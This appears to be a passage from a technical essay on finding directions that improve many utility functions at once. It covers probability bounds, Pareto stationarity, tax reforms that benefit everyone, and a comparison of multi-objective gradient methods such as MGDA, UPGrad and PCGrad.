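For the three gradients with cheese, D² is about 0.063, below 1/3, so Mulgund's condition fails. Bakshi's inequality still guarantees a share of at least 0.2%, but the true share is 2.7%. The bound gets looser as utilities are added. If the cosine between every pair of k utilities is 1/2, D² is 1/2 + 1/(2k). The bound is then 1.3% for ten utilities, where the true share is 9.1%, and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 100 utilities, where the true share is 1%. With D fixed, each extra utility multiplies the bound by e^(1/π)/2, or about 0.69, so the bound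 falls exponentially even when the share doesn't.

Bakshi's paper also contains a better bound for sets that meet Mulgund's condition. An argument in its introductory proof implies that, for a given k and D with D at least 1/√k, the share of directions that improve every utility is smallest when all pairs of gradients have the same cosine. So for any ten gradients with D² = 0.55, at least 9.1% of directions improve all ten utilities. If D stays fixed as k grows, the guaranteed share falls only as a power of k, so the exponential formula is useful only when D is below 1/√k.

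Both bounds can be far too low when one gradient lies between the others. Suppose three gradients lie in a plane at −60°, 0° and 60°. One direction in six raises all three utilities, and the middle gradient is redundant because any direction that raises the other two utilities also raises the middle one. But the affine hull of three different points on a circle is the whole plane, so D is zero and neither bound gives any guarantee. Dropping the redundant gradient leaves two with D = 1/2, and Bakshi's inequality then gives a bound of 13%.

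### Where extra dimensions hurt

Extra dimensions can drastically shrink the share of directions that qualify if they also add candidates. This happens in the earlier case, where an agent counts every gradient within an angle θ of its estimate ĝ as a candidate and so can accept only directions less than 90° − θ from ĝ.

These directions form a cap on the unit sphere of all directions, and the cap's rim has radius cos θ. When the number of dimensions d is large, most of the cap's area lies near its rim, so its share of the sphere shrinks roughly as (cos θ)^d. For θ = 30°, the cap contains 25% of all directions in three dimensions, 6% in ten, and about one in 20 million in 100.

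The cosine between a random direction and ĝ must exceed 0.5 for the direction to qualify, but in d dimensions its size is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d is 100. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the estimate, so a modest error in the estimate can reverse the direction's effect.

A short list of candidates from the same cone rules out far fewer directions than the full cone does. Any two gradients within 30° of ĝ are within 60° of each other, so their cosine is at least 1/2. By Slepian's inequality, k such candidates leave a share of at least 1/(k+1) in any number of dimensions. Ten candidates therefore leave at least 9.1%, and it would take at least about 20 million to bring the share down to the cap's value in 100 dimensions. The full cone allows for errors in 99 perpendicular directions at once, which ten candidates can't cover.

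An agent that knows the estimate ĝ can move along it instead of searching at random. This raises every candidate in the cone at no less than 87% of that candidate's fastest rate, regardless of the number of dimensions. The tiny cap is a problem for an agent that has the same uncertainty but can't calculate ĝ, or for one that wants a direction chosen for an unrelated reason to qualify too.

### Searching a random subspace

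The agent with twenty perpendicular gradients can do far better than trying one direction at a time. It can try a few random directions, record how each affects every utility, and look for a combination that raises them all. To first order, the effect of a combination of directions is the same combination of their recorded effects, so the agent can search for one by linear programming without further trials.

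Trying m directions in this way searches an m-dimensional subspace. Within it, the gradient of each utility is the part of the original gradient that lies in the subspace. If the subspace is random, these parts behave like independent random gradients when the originals are perpendicular and equally long, so Wendel's formula gives the chance that the subspace contains a common improving direction:

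| Random directions tried, m | Chance that some combination raises all 20 utilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 12 | 82% |
| 15 | 99% |
| 20 | 100% |

So 15 trials are almost always enough, whereas independent guesses would need about a million. The figure in the first row is twice the share for a single direction because the agent can also reverse a direction that lowers all twenty utilities.

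The number of trials depends on the number of utilities, not on the dimension of the whole space. If the agent had a million quantities to adjust, measuring the gradients by changing one quantity at a time would take a million trials, but 15 random directions would still be enough to find a common improving direction 99% of the time.

However, moving in such a direction may improve the utilities very slowly. When d is much larger than m, a random subspace contains only a small part of each gradient. With a million dimensions and 100 random directions, the best combination raises all twenty utilities at a rate of about 0.002 per unit of movement, compared with 0.22 for the best direction in the full space. The guaranteed gain δ²/(2L) is about 12,500 times smaller. An agent with noisy measurements might not be able to tell such a small gain from a loss.

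An agent that knows the gradients can also pick a random direction from the improving cone without guessing and rejecting. Theisen and colleagues faced this problem with image classifiers that had 784 adjustable weights. They used a sampler called LIN-ESS, which uses the linear constraints to move around inside the allowed region. With it they obtained 10,000 random classifiers that each labelled every training image correctly, whereas guessing and rejecting could have taken exponentially long.

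### Evidence from many-objective search

Evolutionary algorithms for several objectives keep a population of solutions, alter them at random and usually favour Pareto improvements. Many researchers have reported that these algorithms perform poorly on problems with more than three objectives, which they call "many-objective" problems.

Wang, Deutz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms by Means of Edge-Rotated Cones*, attribute the difficulty of optimizing many objectives to the shrinking share of changes that improve all of them. They assume that random changes are equally likely to move the objectives in any direction, which corresponds to perpendicular gradients of equal length. With k objectives, a share 2/2^k of changes then either improves all of them or worsens all of them, and the rest involve a trade-off. Their remedy drops the requirement that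 no objective get worse and accepts some changes that lower one. This improved several algorithms on problems with four to eight objectives.

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) measured the share of solutions that are Pareto-optimal in small random problems with ten on-off variables, which give 1,024 possible solutions. The share was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with 20.

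Chance alone would produce the last figure. If the objectives are independent, one solution beats another on all 20 about once in a million comparisons, and each solution has only 1,023 others to be compared with. Small changes could still improve every objective if the ten switches were dials, all set between their limits, and each objective changed linearly as a dial turned. The gradients would then meet Wendel's conditions, so with 20 objectives there would be a 50% chance that some small adjustment improves them all. With seven objectives, such an adjustment would always exist.

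In *On the influence of the number of objectives*, Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011) warn that counting the solutions that no other solution beats can be misleading. They propose using the probability of improving the population instead, which depends on the size of the cone of improving directions. For a general class of test problems in which each objective has a single peak, they conjecture that adding an objective makes the search harder, but only by an amount too small to matter in practice. Their experiments support this conjecture.

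The example with ideal points shows how that can happen. Suppose many ideals lie within 5 units of a common centre. From 100 units away, the directions to any two ideals differ by less than 6°, and Slepian's inequality guarantees that at least 45% of random directions qualify with 20 utilities and 41% with 1,000. From 10 units away, the directions can differ by up to 60° and the guarantees drop to 4.8% and 0.1%, but the number of utilities has little effect for most of the way from 100 units to the centre.

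Later experiments also found that the number of objectives is a poor guide to difficulty. Ishibuchi, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Many-Objective Problems Are Not Always Difficult for Pareto Dominance-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested a widely used algorithm, NSGA-II, on 18 types of problem and reached the conclusion in their title. Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues (2007), in *Do additional objectives make a problem harder?*, had already shown that an extra objective can help or hinder the search for Pareto-optimal solutions, depending on which objective it is. Because an extra utility never adds a direction to the improving cone, the help must come from other effects, such as a change in which solutions the algorithm keeps.

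The weights of a language model allow a test in far more dimensions. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more of these random changes improved its score on a given task. But the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random changes by their effect on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and the rankings agreed less in larger models.

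For small enough changes, the correlation between two tasks' gains equals the cosine between their gradients, so unrelated rankings suggest nearly perpendicular gradients. If seven tasks had perpendicular gradients, one random change in 128 would improve all of them. That figure is only a rough guide here, because the changes were too large for a first-order analysis, which predicts that half of them would raise the score on any given task. On some tasks, most of them did.

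Gan and Isola kept the 50 or so best altered models for each task and combined their answers by majority vote, rather than looking for a single change that helps with every task. They also cite earlier findings that training restricted to a small random subspace of the weights often succeeds on a new task. Those findings support searching a subspace for one objective at a time, but several objectives would need more dimensions, and the subspace would have to contain a direction that improves them all.

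## Why does every such direction vanish at a Pareto-optimal point?

At a Pareto-optimal point, no feasible direction improves every candidate utility function. Along such a direction, each utility would rise at a positive initial rate, so a short enough step would raise them all. That step would be a Pareto improvement, and a Pareto-optimal point has none.

The argument only requires that no nearby feasible point is better for every utility, a condition called local weak Pareto optimality. *Computation and analysis of Pareto critical sets* (Gebken, 2021) therefore states the result under this weaker condition.

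If the agent can move in any direction, Gordan's theorem now gives weights that make the weighted sum of the gradients zero, so the point is Pareto-stationary. Gebken credits this condition to a 1951 paper by Kuhn and Tucker. In *Objective-Function Free Multi-Objective Optimization*, De Santis, Eichfelder and Porcelli (2026) derive the same weights as Lagrange multipliers in the search for the direction that maximizes the slowest rate of improvement.

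The proof assumes that every utility has a gradient. The function u = −|x| peaks at zero but has no gradient there. For utilities with kinks like this, Gebken collects the limits of the gradients at nearby points. For u at zero, these limits are 1 and −1. At a Pareto-optimal point, the convex hull of these limits for all the utilities contains the origin.

### What the weights mean

The gradient of the weighted sum λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_k u_k is λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k. If the weights make this gradient zero, a small move in any direction leaves the weighted sum unchanged to first order. The weighted sum is the expected utility of an agent whose probabilities for the candidates equal these weights, so no small move would change that agent's expected utility to first order.

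The weights also give the exchange rate between utilities. In the earlier example with ideal points at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the gradients at (2, 0) are (−4, 0) and (16, 0), and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel them. A short move towards the second ideal raises u_2 by four units for each unit that u_1 loses, which matches the four-to-one ratio of the weight on u_1 to the weight on u_2.

A Pareto-optimal point can be a stationary point of a weighted sum without being its maximum. Suppose the state is a single number x, with u_1 = e^x and u_2 = e^(−x). Any change in x raises one utility and lowers the other, so every x is Pareto-optimal. At x = 0 the slopes are 1 and −1, so they cancel under equal weights. But the average utility is lowest there, and an agent trying to maximise it would move away. Gebken notes that maximising weighted sums is guaranteed to find every Pareto-optimal point only if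 the utilities are concave (in Gebken's terms, if the functions to be minimised are convex).

### Stationary points that are not optimal

A Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal. With the single utility u = x³, the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so no direction has a positive initial rate of increase, yet any increase in x raises u. This can also happen when no gradient is zero. If u_1 = x + y² and u_2 = −x + y², the gradients at the origin are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel, but moving a distance t along the y-axis raises both utilities by t². An agent would need second derivatives or a trial step to detect this improvement.

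In one of Gebken's examples, no stationary point is optimal. With the signs changed for maximisation, the utilities are u_1 = (x² + y²)/2 and u_2 = xy − x − y. The gradients cancel on the line x + y = 1 and on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At (0.5, 0.5), for instance, the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the utilities are 0.25 and −0.75. Both utilities are higher at (3, 3), where they are 9 and 3. They keep growing without limit further along the diagonal, so for every point, some other point has higher values of both utilities.

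Concave utilities rule this out. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any other state y,

u_i(y) ≤ u_i(x) + g_i·(y − x).

If we multiply each of these inequalities by its cancelling weight and add them up, the gradient terms disappear. The weighted sum of the utilities is therefore no higher at y than at x. So no state is better than x for every utility, which means x is weakly Pareto-optimal. If every weight is positive, x is fully Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement would raise the weighted sum.

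Another sufficient condition for a weakly Pareto-optimal state x to be fully Pareto optimal is that every utility is strictly concave (Hu et al.; De Santis et al.). If some other state were at least as good as x under every utility, strict concavity would make the state halfway between them better than x under every utility, so x would not be weakly Pareto optimal.

Without strict concavity or positive weights, a stationary point may be only weakly optimal. For example, if one utility is at its peak, its gradient is zero, so putting all the weight on it makes the point stationary, even if another utility could still rise without lowering the first.

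### Points on a boundary

A Pareto-optimal point can have many common improving directions if all of them are infeasible. If each utility is the amount of one topping and the pizzeria allows at most 100 grams of each, a pizza with 100 grams of both is Pareto-optimal. The gradients are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a quarter of all directions would raise both utilities, and the guaranteed rate δ is still 0.707.

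The balance must include the constraints, as in Motzkin's theorem. Any permitted direction v satisfies b_1·v ≥ 0 and b_2·v ≥ 0, with b_1 = (−1, 0) and b_2 = (0, −1), and

½g_1 + ½g_2 + ½b_1 + ½b_2 = 0.

The weight on a constraint measures how much the objective could improve if the constraint were relaxed. If the pizzeria allowed one more gram of pepperoni, the average of the two utilities could rise by ½.

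Motzkin's theorem applies directly to linear limits because the agent can move at least a short way in any direction that satisfies the inequalities. With curved limits, the agent may be unable to move in a direction that satisfies them to first order. Suppose the limits are y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −x². The origin is then the only feasible point, so it is Pareto-optimal for any utilities. But if every utility equals x, the direction (1, 0) raises them all and satisfies both limits to first order. The gradients of the limits, (0, 1) and (0, −1), cancel each other. If nonnegative weights make the gradients of the utilities and limits sum to zero, every utility's weight must be zero.

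Suppose some direction leads strictly inside every limit that the agent has reached. We can treat these limits as additional utilities, as Gebken does to extend results to constrained problems. At a Pareto-optimal point, no direction raises every item on the combined list, so by Gordan's theorem the gradients on that list sum to zero under some nonnegative weights that aren't all zero. Because the assumed direction raises every limit, the weights can't all be on the limits, so at least one utility has a positive weight.

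### How the cone closes

Suppose each candidate utility has its own ideal state a_i and falls with half the squared distance from it:

u_i(x) = −½|x − a_i|².

The gradient is then a_i − x, the arrow from the current state x to the ideal a_i. A weighted average of these arrows leads from x to the same weighted average of the ideals. The gradient hull is therefore the convex hull of the ideals shifted by −x, and it contains the origin exactly when x lies in the convex hull of the ideals. Because the utilities are strictly concave, the convex hull of the ideals is the set of Pareto-optimal points. Gebken describes the same problem as choosing a location close to several given points. When x is outside the hull of the ideals, δ is the distance from x to that hull, and the direction that maximizes the slowest rate of improvement points to the nearest point of the hull.

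With ideals at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the Pareto-optimal points form the segment between them. From a height h above its middle, the angle between the gradients is 2 arctan(1/h), which gives these values:

| Height h (equal to δ) | Angle between gradients | Directions that raise both | Best guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11° | 47% | 50 |
| 1 | 90° | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 169° | 3% | 0.005 |
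| 0.01 | 179° | 0.3% | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 0 |

The improving cone narrows gradually as the agent approaches the segment. At a small distance h from the segment, about h/π of all directions raise both utilities, and the gain from the best step is h²/2. If the distance falls to a tenth, the share of improving directions falls to about a tenth and the gain from the best step to a hundredth.

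If the utilities are concave and δ is small, no move of moderate length can raise all of them by much. Averaging the tangent inequalities with the weights that give the shortest vector w shows that the smallest gain among the utilities from a move to y is at most w·(y − x), which is at most δ times the distance moved. This bound can fail without concavity. For u = x³ at x = 0.01, δ is only 0.0003, but moving to x = 1 raises u by almost 1.

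The share of qualifying directions can also drop suddenly from half to none, if the agent moves along the line through the two ideals and reaches an end of the segment. δ still shrinks smoothly to zero, because it equals the agent's remaining distance to that end. Hu and colleagues use δ to measure how far a point is from being Pareto-stationary, and note that it changes continuously whenever the gradients do.

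The Pareto-optimal points lie on a straight segment here because both utilities measure distance in the same way. Gebken gives an example where they don't. With the signs changed, its utilities are u_1 = −(5x² + 4xy + y²), with its ideal at (0, 0), and u_2 = −((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²), with its ideal at (1, 1). At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the gradients are (−7, −3) and (1, 1). These aren't opposite, so some direction raises both utilities. At (0, 0.5), the gradients are (−2, −1) and (2, 1), which cancel. The Pareto-optimal points form a curve through (0, 0.5) that joins the two ideals.

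### How many points are stationary

We can estimate the dimension of the set of stationary points by counting equations. A stationary point has d coordinates and k weights, which gives d + k unknowns. The weighted gradients must sum to zero in each coordinate, which gives d equations, and the weights must sum to one, which gives one more. If these equations are independent, k − 1 degrees of freedom remain.

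If there are no more utilities than the d dimensions of the space, the stationary points typically form a set of at most d − 1 dimensions. This set has no volume, so an agent that starts at a random state almost never starts on it. For example, the hull of three ideals in three-dimensional space is a flat triangle. Training a network with a million weights on seven objectives would typically give a six-dimensional set of stationary points in a million-dimensional space.

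When k exceeds d, the stationary points can fill regions. If three ideals in the plane form a triangle, an agent that starts anywhere inside it has no direction that improves all three utilities. But more utilities don't always have this effect. In the earlier example, a thousand utilities all rise with both toppings, so no point is stationary.

Gebken, building on work by Hillermeier, shows that the combined points and weights form a smooth surface of k − 1 dimensions near a solution if every cancelling weight is positive and the average of the utilities' second-derivative matrices, using those weights, is invertible. This average is always invertible if the utilities are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

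The stationary points are the projection of this surface onto the space of states, so they may form a set with folds even when the surface is smooth. If the condition fails, the surface itself may not be smooth. In the example where no stationary point is optimal, the condition fails at (0.5, 0.5), where the line and the segment cross.

In 1973 Stephen Smale proposed, without proof, that under suitable assumptions the stationary points form a deformed simplex. A simplex is a segment for two utilities, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. According to Gebken, later authors showed this for concave utilities when k is at most d and the gradients satisfy a rank condition. With three utilities, each corner of the triangle is the peak of one utility, and each edge consists of the points that are stationary for one pair.

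Gebken extends the result about edges to any number of utilities, including ones that aren't concave. Under a condition on the second derivatives, every boundary point of the stationary set is also stationary for some smaller group of the utilities. For example, if four utilities have their ideals at the corners of a square, each point on a side is stationary for the two utilities whose ideals are at the ends of that side.

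Since an extra candidate never adds a common improving direction, a longer list can only give the agent more places to stop.

### How repeated improvements approach the set

As shown earlier, a step of length δ/L along the shortest vector w raises every utility by at least δ²/(2L), where L limits how fast the gradients change. Suppose some utility can rise by at most G above its starting level. The guaranteed gains over T steps then add up to at most G, so the smallest δ during those steps satisfies

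δ² ≤ 2LG/T.

The smallest δ therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T. To guarantee a value ten times smaller, the agent needs a hundred times as many steps. Fliege and colleagues prove the same rate when the agent finds its step sizes by backtracking.

Hu and colleagues show that the agent can replace w with any direction v in the gradient hull that lowers no utility to first order. Such a direction has the form v = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_k g_k. Every rate g_i·v is at least zero and no weight λ_i exceeds one, so the rates add up to at least λ_1(g_1·v) + … + λ_k(g_k·v) = |v|². Every vector in the hull has a length of at least δ, so the sum of the utilities rises at a rate of at least δ² when the agent moves in proportion to v. The argument about limited gains then applies to that sum.

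The rates are better for concave utilities. Fliege and colleagues show that, if the states converge, the gap between the current and final values of a weighted sum of the utilities shrinks as 1/T. The weights are averages over the steps already taken, so the agent can't know the weighted sum in advance. Hu and colleagues prove a 1/T rate without assuming convergence, for any directions in the hull, as long as no step lowers any utility. If the utilities are strongly concave and the states converge, the distance to the final state shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

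These results assume that the agent knows L or can test trial moves. The method of De Santis and colleagues requires neither. It never evaluates the utilities, and it moves by w divided by √(c + the sum of the squared lengths of all the w vectors so far), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. It still achieves a rate of 1/√T, but it can overshoot. In the example with ideals at (0, 0) and (10, 0), if the agent starts at (5, 0.1) with c = 0.01, then w is (0, −0.2) and the first step has length 0.2/√0.05, or about 0.89. This step ends on the other side of the segment and lowers both utilities by about 0.62, so the method doesn't suit an agent that must improve every candidate at every step.

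An agent that converges to the stationary set can reach different points in it, depending on where it starts. If the ideals are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), an agent that follows w moves straight to the nearest point of the segment between them. From (0.5, 1) it ends at (0.5, 0), from (−0.5, 1) at (−0.5, 0), and from (3, 4) at (1, 0), the second ideal.

The end point also depends on the rule for choosing directions. If the agent starts at (0.5, 1), scales both gradients to length one and takes very short steps, it approaches both ideals at the same speed. The difference between its distances to them stays at 0.685, so it ends at about (0.34, 0). Following the unscaled w raises each utility by 0.5, while the scaled version raises u_1 by 0.72 and u_2 by 0.41.

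Any point strictly between (−0.118, 0) and (0.803, 0) is better for both utilities than the starting point (0.5, 1), and the agent could reach any of them in a single move. Each of these points is Pareto-optimal, so moving from one to another would lower one of the utilities. Requiring unanimity therefore rules out staying at the starting point but doesn't determine which of these points the agent should move to.

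### Tax reforms that benefit everyone

Economists use the same test to check whether a tax reform could benefit everyone. The tax rates are the coordinates of the state, a reform is a direction, and each household has a utility function. The utilities belong to different people, but the geometry is the same as for one uncertain agent. Guesnerie (1977) started this line of work in *On the direction of tax reform*. Guesnerie (1979) also characterised the improving directions when commodity taxes pay for a public good, in *Financing Public Goods with Commodity Taxes*.

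Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, applied the test to India's taxes on goods in 1979–80. If the tax on a kilo of rice rises by one rupee, a household that buys 20 kilos loses about 20 rupees to first order. Each household's gradient, in money terms, is therefore the negative of the list of quantities it buys. The government also needs revenue, and the gradient of revenue, r, depends on current taxes and on how demand responds to prices.

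By Farkas' lemma, either some reform raises revenue without making any household worse off, or r is a non-negative combination of the households' lists of purchases. The coefficients are welfare weights, the values a government would have to place on an extra rupee for each household if it considered the current taxes optimal. If no non-negative weights exist, a reform can benefit everyone, because the government can use the extra revenue to cut the tax on something every household buys.

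Ahmad and Stern divided the goods into nine groups and sorted the households into nine groups by spending per person. Only one set of weights fitted the existing taxes, and five of the nine weights were negative, including −126 for the poorest group. They then used linear programming to find improving reforms, allowing the revenue from each group of goods to change by at most one rupee. The reform that raised the most revenue brought in 0.32 rupees and left no household group worse off. With 28 household groups, the gain was still 0.21 rupees.

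The gain is smaller because each new household group adds a requirement, which can only rule out reforms. Even with 28 groups, a reform that helps the average household in each group may hurt a household with unusual purchases. The demand estimates also came from older data, which Ahmad and Stern adjusted to match spending in 1979–80.

Ahmad and Stern's results also show that unanimity can leave the direction of a tax change undecided. The reform that raised the most revenue increased the tax on cereals. Another reform, which helped the poorest group as much as possible without reducing revenue or hurting any other group, lowered it. Neither made any of the nine groups worse off. Ahmad and Stern deliberately leave the choice among improving directions open, partly because considerations missing from the model might settle it.

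*Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen, 2023) extends the test to income taxes, where a reform can change the tax rate at every level of income. In the paper's model, the government divides any extra revenue equally among everyone. The paper shows that no reform direction benefits everyone exactly when the welfare weights are non-negative at almost every income. Earlier economists had recognised that negative weights indicate inefficiency, but had not shown that non-negative weights rule out such a reform.

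The test uses a function R(y). Suppose the government raises the marginal tax rate in a narrow bracket around income y, so that everyone who earns more owes one extra dollar. R(y) is the resulting revenue per member of the population. A reform that benefits everyone exists in each of these cases:

- R(y) is negative somewhere, so a tax cut there pays for itself.
- R(y) is above 1 somewhere, so a tax increase there raises enough to compensate even those who pay more.
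- R(y) is higher at some income than at a lower one. Cutting the rate near the lower income and raising it near the higher one then reduces the tax on people in between, raises nobody's tax and still increases revenue.

If none of these holds, no continuous reform direction benefits everyone, however many brackets it changes.

The US tax and welfare system failed the test for single parents in 1974. Many of them faced effective marginal tax rates above 70% because their benefits shrank as they earned more. Bierbrauer and colleagues estimate that R was negative for annual incomes between about $1,500 and $5,400, based on a parent with two children in California. They found only negligible inefficiencies for childless singles.

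In 1975, the government introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit, which cut marginal rates for working parents by ten percentage points up to $4,000 and raised them by the same amount between $4,000 and $8,000. Under plausible estimates of how people respond to taxes, this reform did not benefit everyone, but a similar one covering incomes up to about $10,250 would have. Under those estimates, an improving direction existed, but the government did not choose one, even though its reform had the right general form.

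Bierbrauer and colleagues note that picking the best improving reform requires an objective. They use the revenue left after compensating the people whose taxes rise most, which is also the smallest gain that anyone receives. This is the slowest rate again, but measured in dollars and with a cap on the change in marginal tax rates instead of a fixed length for the move. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proposes a common unit for households' gains so that a government can add them up, and notes that the resulting choice of reform may differ significantly from the one that maximises the total gain in money.

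## How are these directions computed, and how well do the methods train models?

The most widely used method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), repeatedly moves along the shortest vector in the gradient hull. According to Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Mukai (1980), Fliege and Svaiter (2000) and Désidéri (2012) proposed it independently. Each step has four parts:

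1. Calculate the gradient g_i of each utility.
2. Calculate the inner product g_i·g_j of every pair of gradients, including each gradient with itself.
3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that give the weighted average the smallest squared length. The squared length is the sum of λ_i λ_j (g_i·g_j) over all i and j.
4. Move a short distance along that weighted average.

The third part is a quadratic programme with k unknowns, however large d is. With four objectives, it needs only ten inner products, even for a network with a billion weights.

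For two gradients, the weight on g_1 is λ_1 = (|g_2|² − g_1·g_2)/|g_1 − g_2|², with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Suppose g_1 = (4, 1) and g_2 = (−1, 1). Then |g_2|² = 2 and g_1·g_2 = −3, so λ_1 = 5/25 = 0.2. The weighted average is 0.2(4, 1) + 0.8(−1, 1) = (0, 1), which raises both utilities at rate 1. The plain average, (1.5, 1), raises u_1 at rate 7 but lowers u_2 at rate 0.5.

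With more utilities, a solver can apply the same formula repeatedly. It starts with any weighted average of the gradients, finds the utility that this average raises most slowly (or lowers fastest), and replaces the average with the shortest mixture of the average and that utility's gradient. It stops when every utility rises at a rate at least equal to the squared length of the average.

The agent can also use linear programming if it limits the change in each coordinate instead of the length of the move. It then maximises t subject to g_i·v ≥ t for every utility and −1 ≤ v_j ≤ 1 for every coordinate. In the example this again gives (0, 1). For a large network the programme has an unknown for every weight, but only the part of v in the span of the gradients affects the rates g_i·v. The agent can therefore write v as c_1 g_1 + … + c_k g_k, limit the coefficients instead of the coordinates,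 and solve for them using the same inner products.

### Projecting a preferred direction

If an agent already has a preferred direction, such as the average of the gradients, it can project that direction onto the closed improving cone (the dual cone of the gradients) by finding the nearest vector that lowers no utility. Hu and colleagues show in their proof that the projection only adds non-negative multiples of the gradients to the original direction, so computing it is also a quadratic programme in k unknowns.

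In the example, the method, called DualProj, adds a quarter of g_2 to the average (1.5, 1), which gives (1.25, 1.25). Moving in this direction leaves u_2 unchanged to first order, because the point of the cone nearest the average lies on the cone's boundary. DualProj ensures that no utility falls to first order, but not that every utility rises.

UPGrad projects each gradient separately onto the closed cone of directions that lower no utility, then averages the results. Here the projections are (2.5, 2.5) and (−0.29, 1.18), and their average is (1.10, 1.84), which raises both utilities. The average raises every utility whenever some direction does. Each projection p_i of g_i lowers no utility, and it raises u_i at rate |p_i|², since the correction from g_i to p_i is perpendicular to p_i. That rate is zero only if no direction in the cone raises u_i.

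### Rules that only reduce conflict

PCGrad also corrects each gradient and averages the results, but it compares each gradient with the others one at a time, removing any conflicting component before moving on to the next. With two utilities, this is the same as UPGrad. With three, removing one conflict can bring back an earlier one. Hu and colleagues give the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1) as an example. The direction (0, 0, 1) raises all three utilities, but PCGrad's direction lowers the first at a rate of about 0.47.

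Among the vectors within a distance c|g_0| of the average gradient g_0, CAGrad chooses the one that makes the slowest-improving utility improve fastest. If c is at least 1, this region includes short moves along any direction that improves every utility, so CAGrad finds such a direction whenever one exists. If c is smaller, CAGrad may miss it. In the two-gradient example, CAGrad raises both utilities if c is above about 0.2 and lowers u_2 if c is below that.

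Nash-MTL treats the choice of direction as a bargaining problem and maximises the product of the utilities' rates of improvement. It guarantees a common improving direction, unlike methods that only reduce conflict. For two utilities, its direction is the same as MGDA's when the gradients are scaled to length one.

This table gives each method's rates for g_1 = (4, 1) and g_2 = (−1, 1), per unit of movement:

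| Method | Rate of u_1 | Rate of u_2 | Raises every utility whenever some direction does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the gradients | 3.88 | −0.28 | No |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| MGDA, gradients scaled to length one | 2.03 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Nash-MTL | 2.03 | 0.70 | Yes |
| UPGrad | 2.92 | 0.34 | Yes |
| DualProj | 3.54 | 0 | No, but lowers none |
| PCGrad | 2.92 | 0.34 | Only with two utilities |
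| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 3.03 | 0.29 | Only if c is at least 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.1 | 3.73 | −0.14 | Only if c is at least 1 |

### Convergence and early stopping

The last section described Hu and colleagues' convergence result for directions that lie in the gradient hull and lower no utility. The result covers MGDA, UPGrad, DualProj, Nash-MTL, and CAGrad with c of at least 1, once the agent rescales their directions to lie in the hull. It also allows the agent to switch between these methods from step to step. Earlier proofs for Nash-MTL assumed linearly independent gradients.

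The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Maximising a fixed weighted sum also leads to a Pareto-stationary point, even if it lowers some utilities along the way. So convergence to such a point doesn't show that a method's steps improved every utility.

A method that stops at a stationary point can also stop too early. Hu and Yu give an example with three utilities, u_i = −(x_0² + x_i²) for i = 1, 2 and 3. All three peak when every coordinate is zero. But if x_0 and x_1 reach zero first, the gradient of u_1 is zero, so MGDA stops no matter how far x_2 and x_3 are from zero, whereas UPGrad would keep moving.

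To fix this, Hu and Yu split the coordinates into groups and calculate a shortest vector for each group, using only the utilities that depend on that group. Here x_2 affects only u_2, so the agent can keep changing x_2 to improve u_2 after u_1 has peaked. But some coordinates must stay together. With u_1 = −((x − y)² + x²) and u_2 = −((x − y)² + y²), treating x and y separately can stop the agent anywhere on the line x = y, even though both utilities peak at (0, 0). Hu and Yu's algorithm therefore merges coordinates whose links to the utilities form a loop, as they do for x and y here.

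Methods that lower no utility can still give very different results. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The objectives were accuracy and two measures of equal treatment between groups. DualProj reached 79.0% accuracy, with gaps of 54.0 and 6.2 percentage points between the groups. MGDA did worse on all three objectives, with 75.7% accuracy and gaps of 61.0 and 7.6 points. The standard version of Nash-MTL was unstable because it takes steps of fixed length, which overshoot near a stationary point. Rescaling its direction to lie in the convex hull of the gradients fixed this.

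Hu and colleagues also tested an attack on MGDA. Ten clients jointly trained an image classifier while an attacker submitted the negative of one client's gradient, plus a little noise. Two opposite gradients bring the shortest vector close to zero, so training almost stopped. Under this attack, MGDA reached 21.1% accuracy, against 54.1% for a baseline with no attacker. UPGrad reached 51.1%, and a version of MGDA that caps each gradient's weight at 0.1 reached 51.5%. With eleven gradients, that cap makes the weights nearly equal, so the method is close to an ordinary average and no longer guarantees that every utility rises.

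### Noisy gradients

Training usually estimates gradients from a small random batch of examples, so a direction that improves every estimated utility may lower a true one. Suppose the true gradients are still (4, 1) and (−1, 1), but one batch gives an estimate of (2, 1) for the second. The shortest vector is then (2, 1), which appears to raise both utilities but lowers u_2 at rate 1. Errors shorter than δ can't cause such a reversal, but here δ is 1 and the error has length 3. As the agent nears a Pareto-stationary point, δ shrinks and smaller errors become harmful. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so an agent whose δ has fallen to a tenth needs batches about a hundred times as large.

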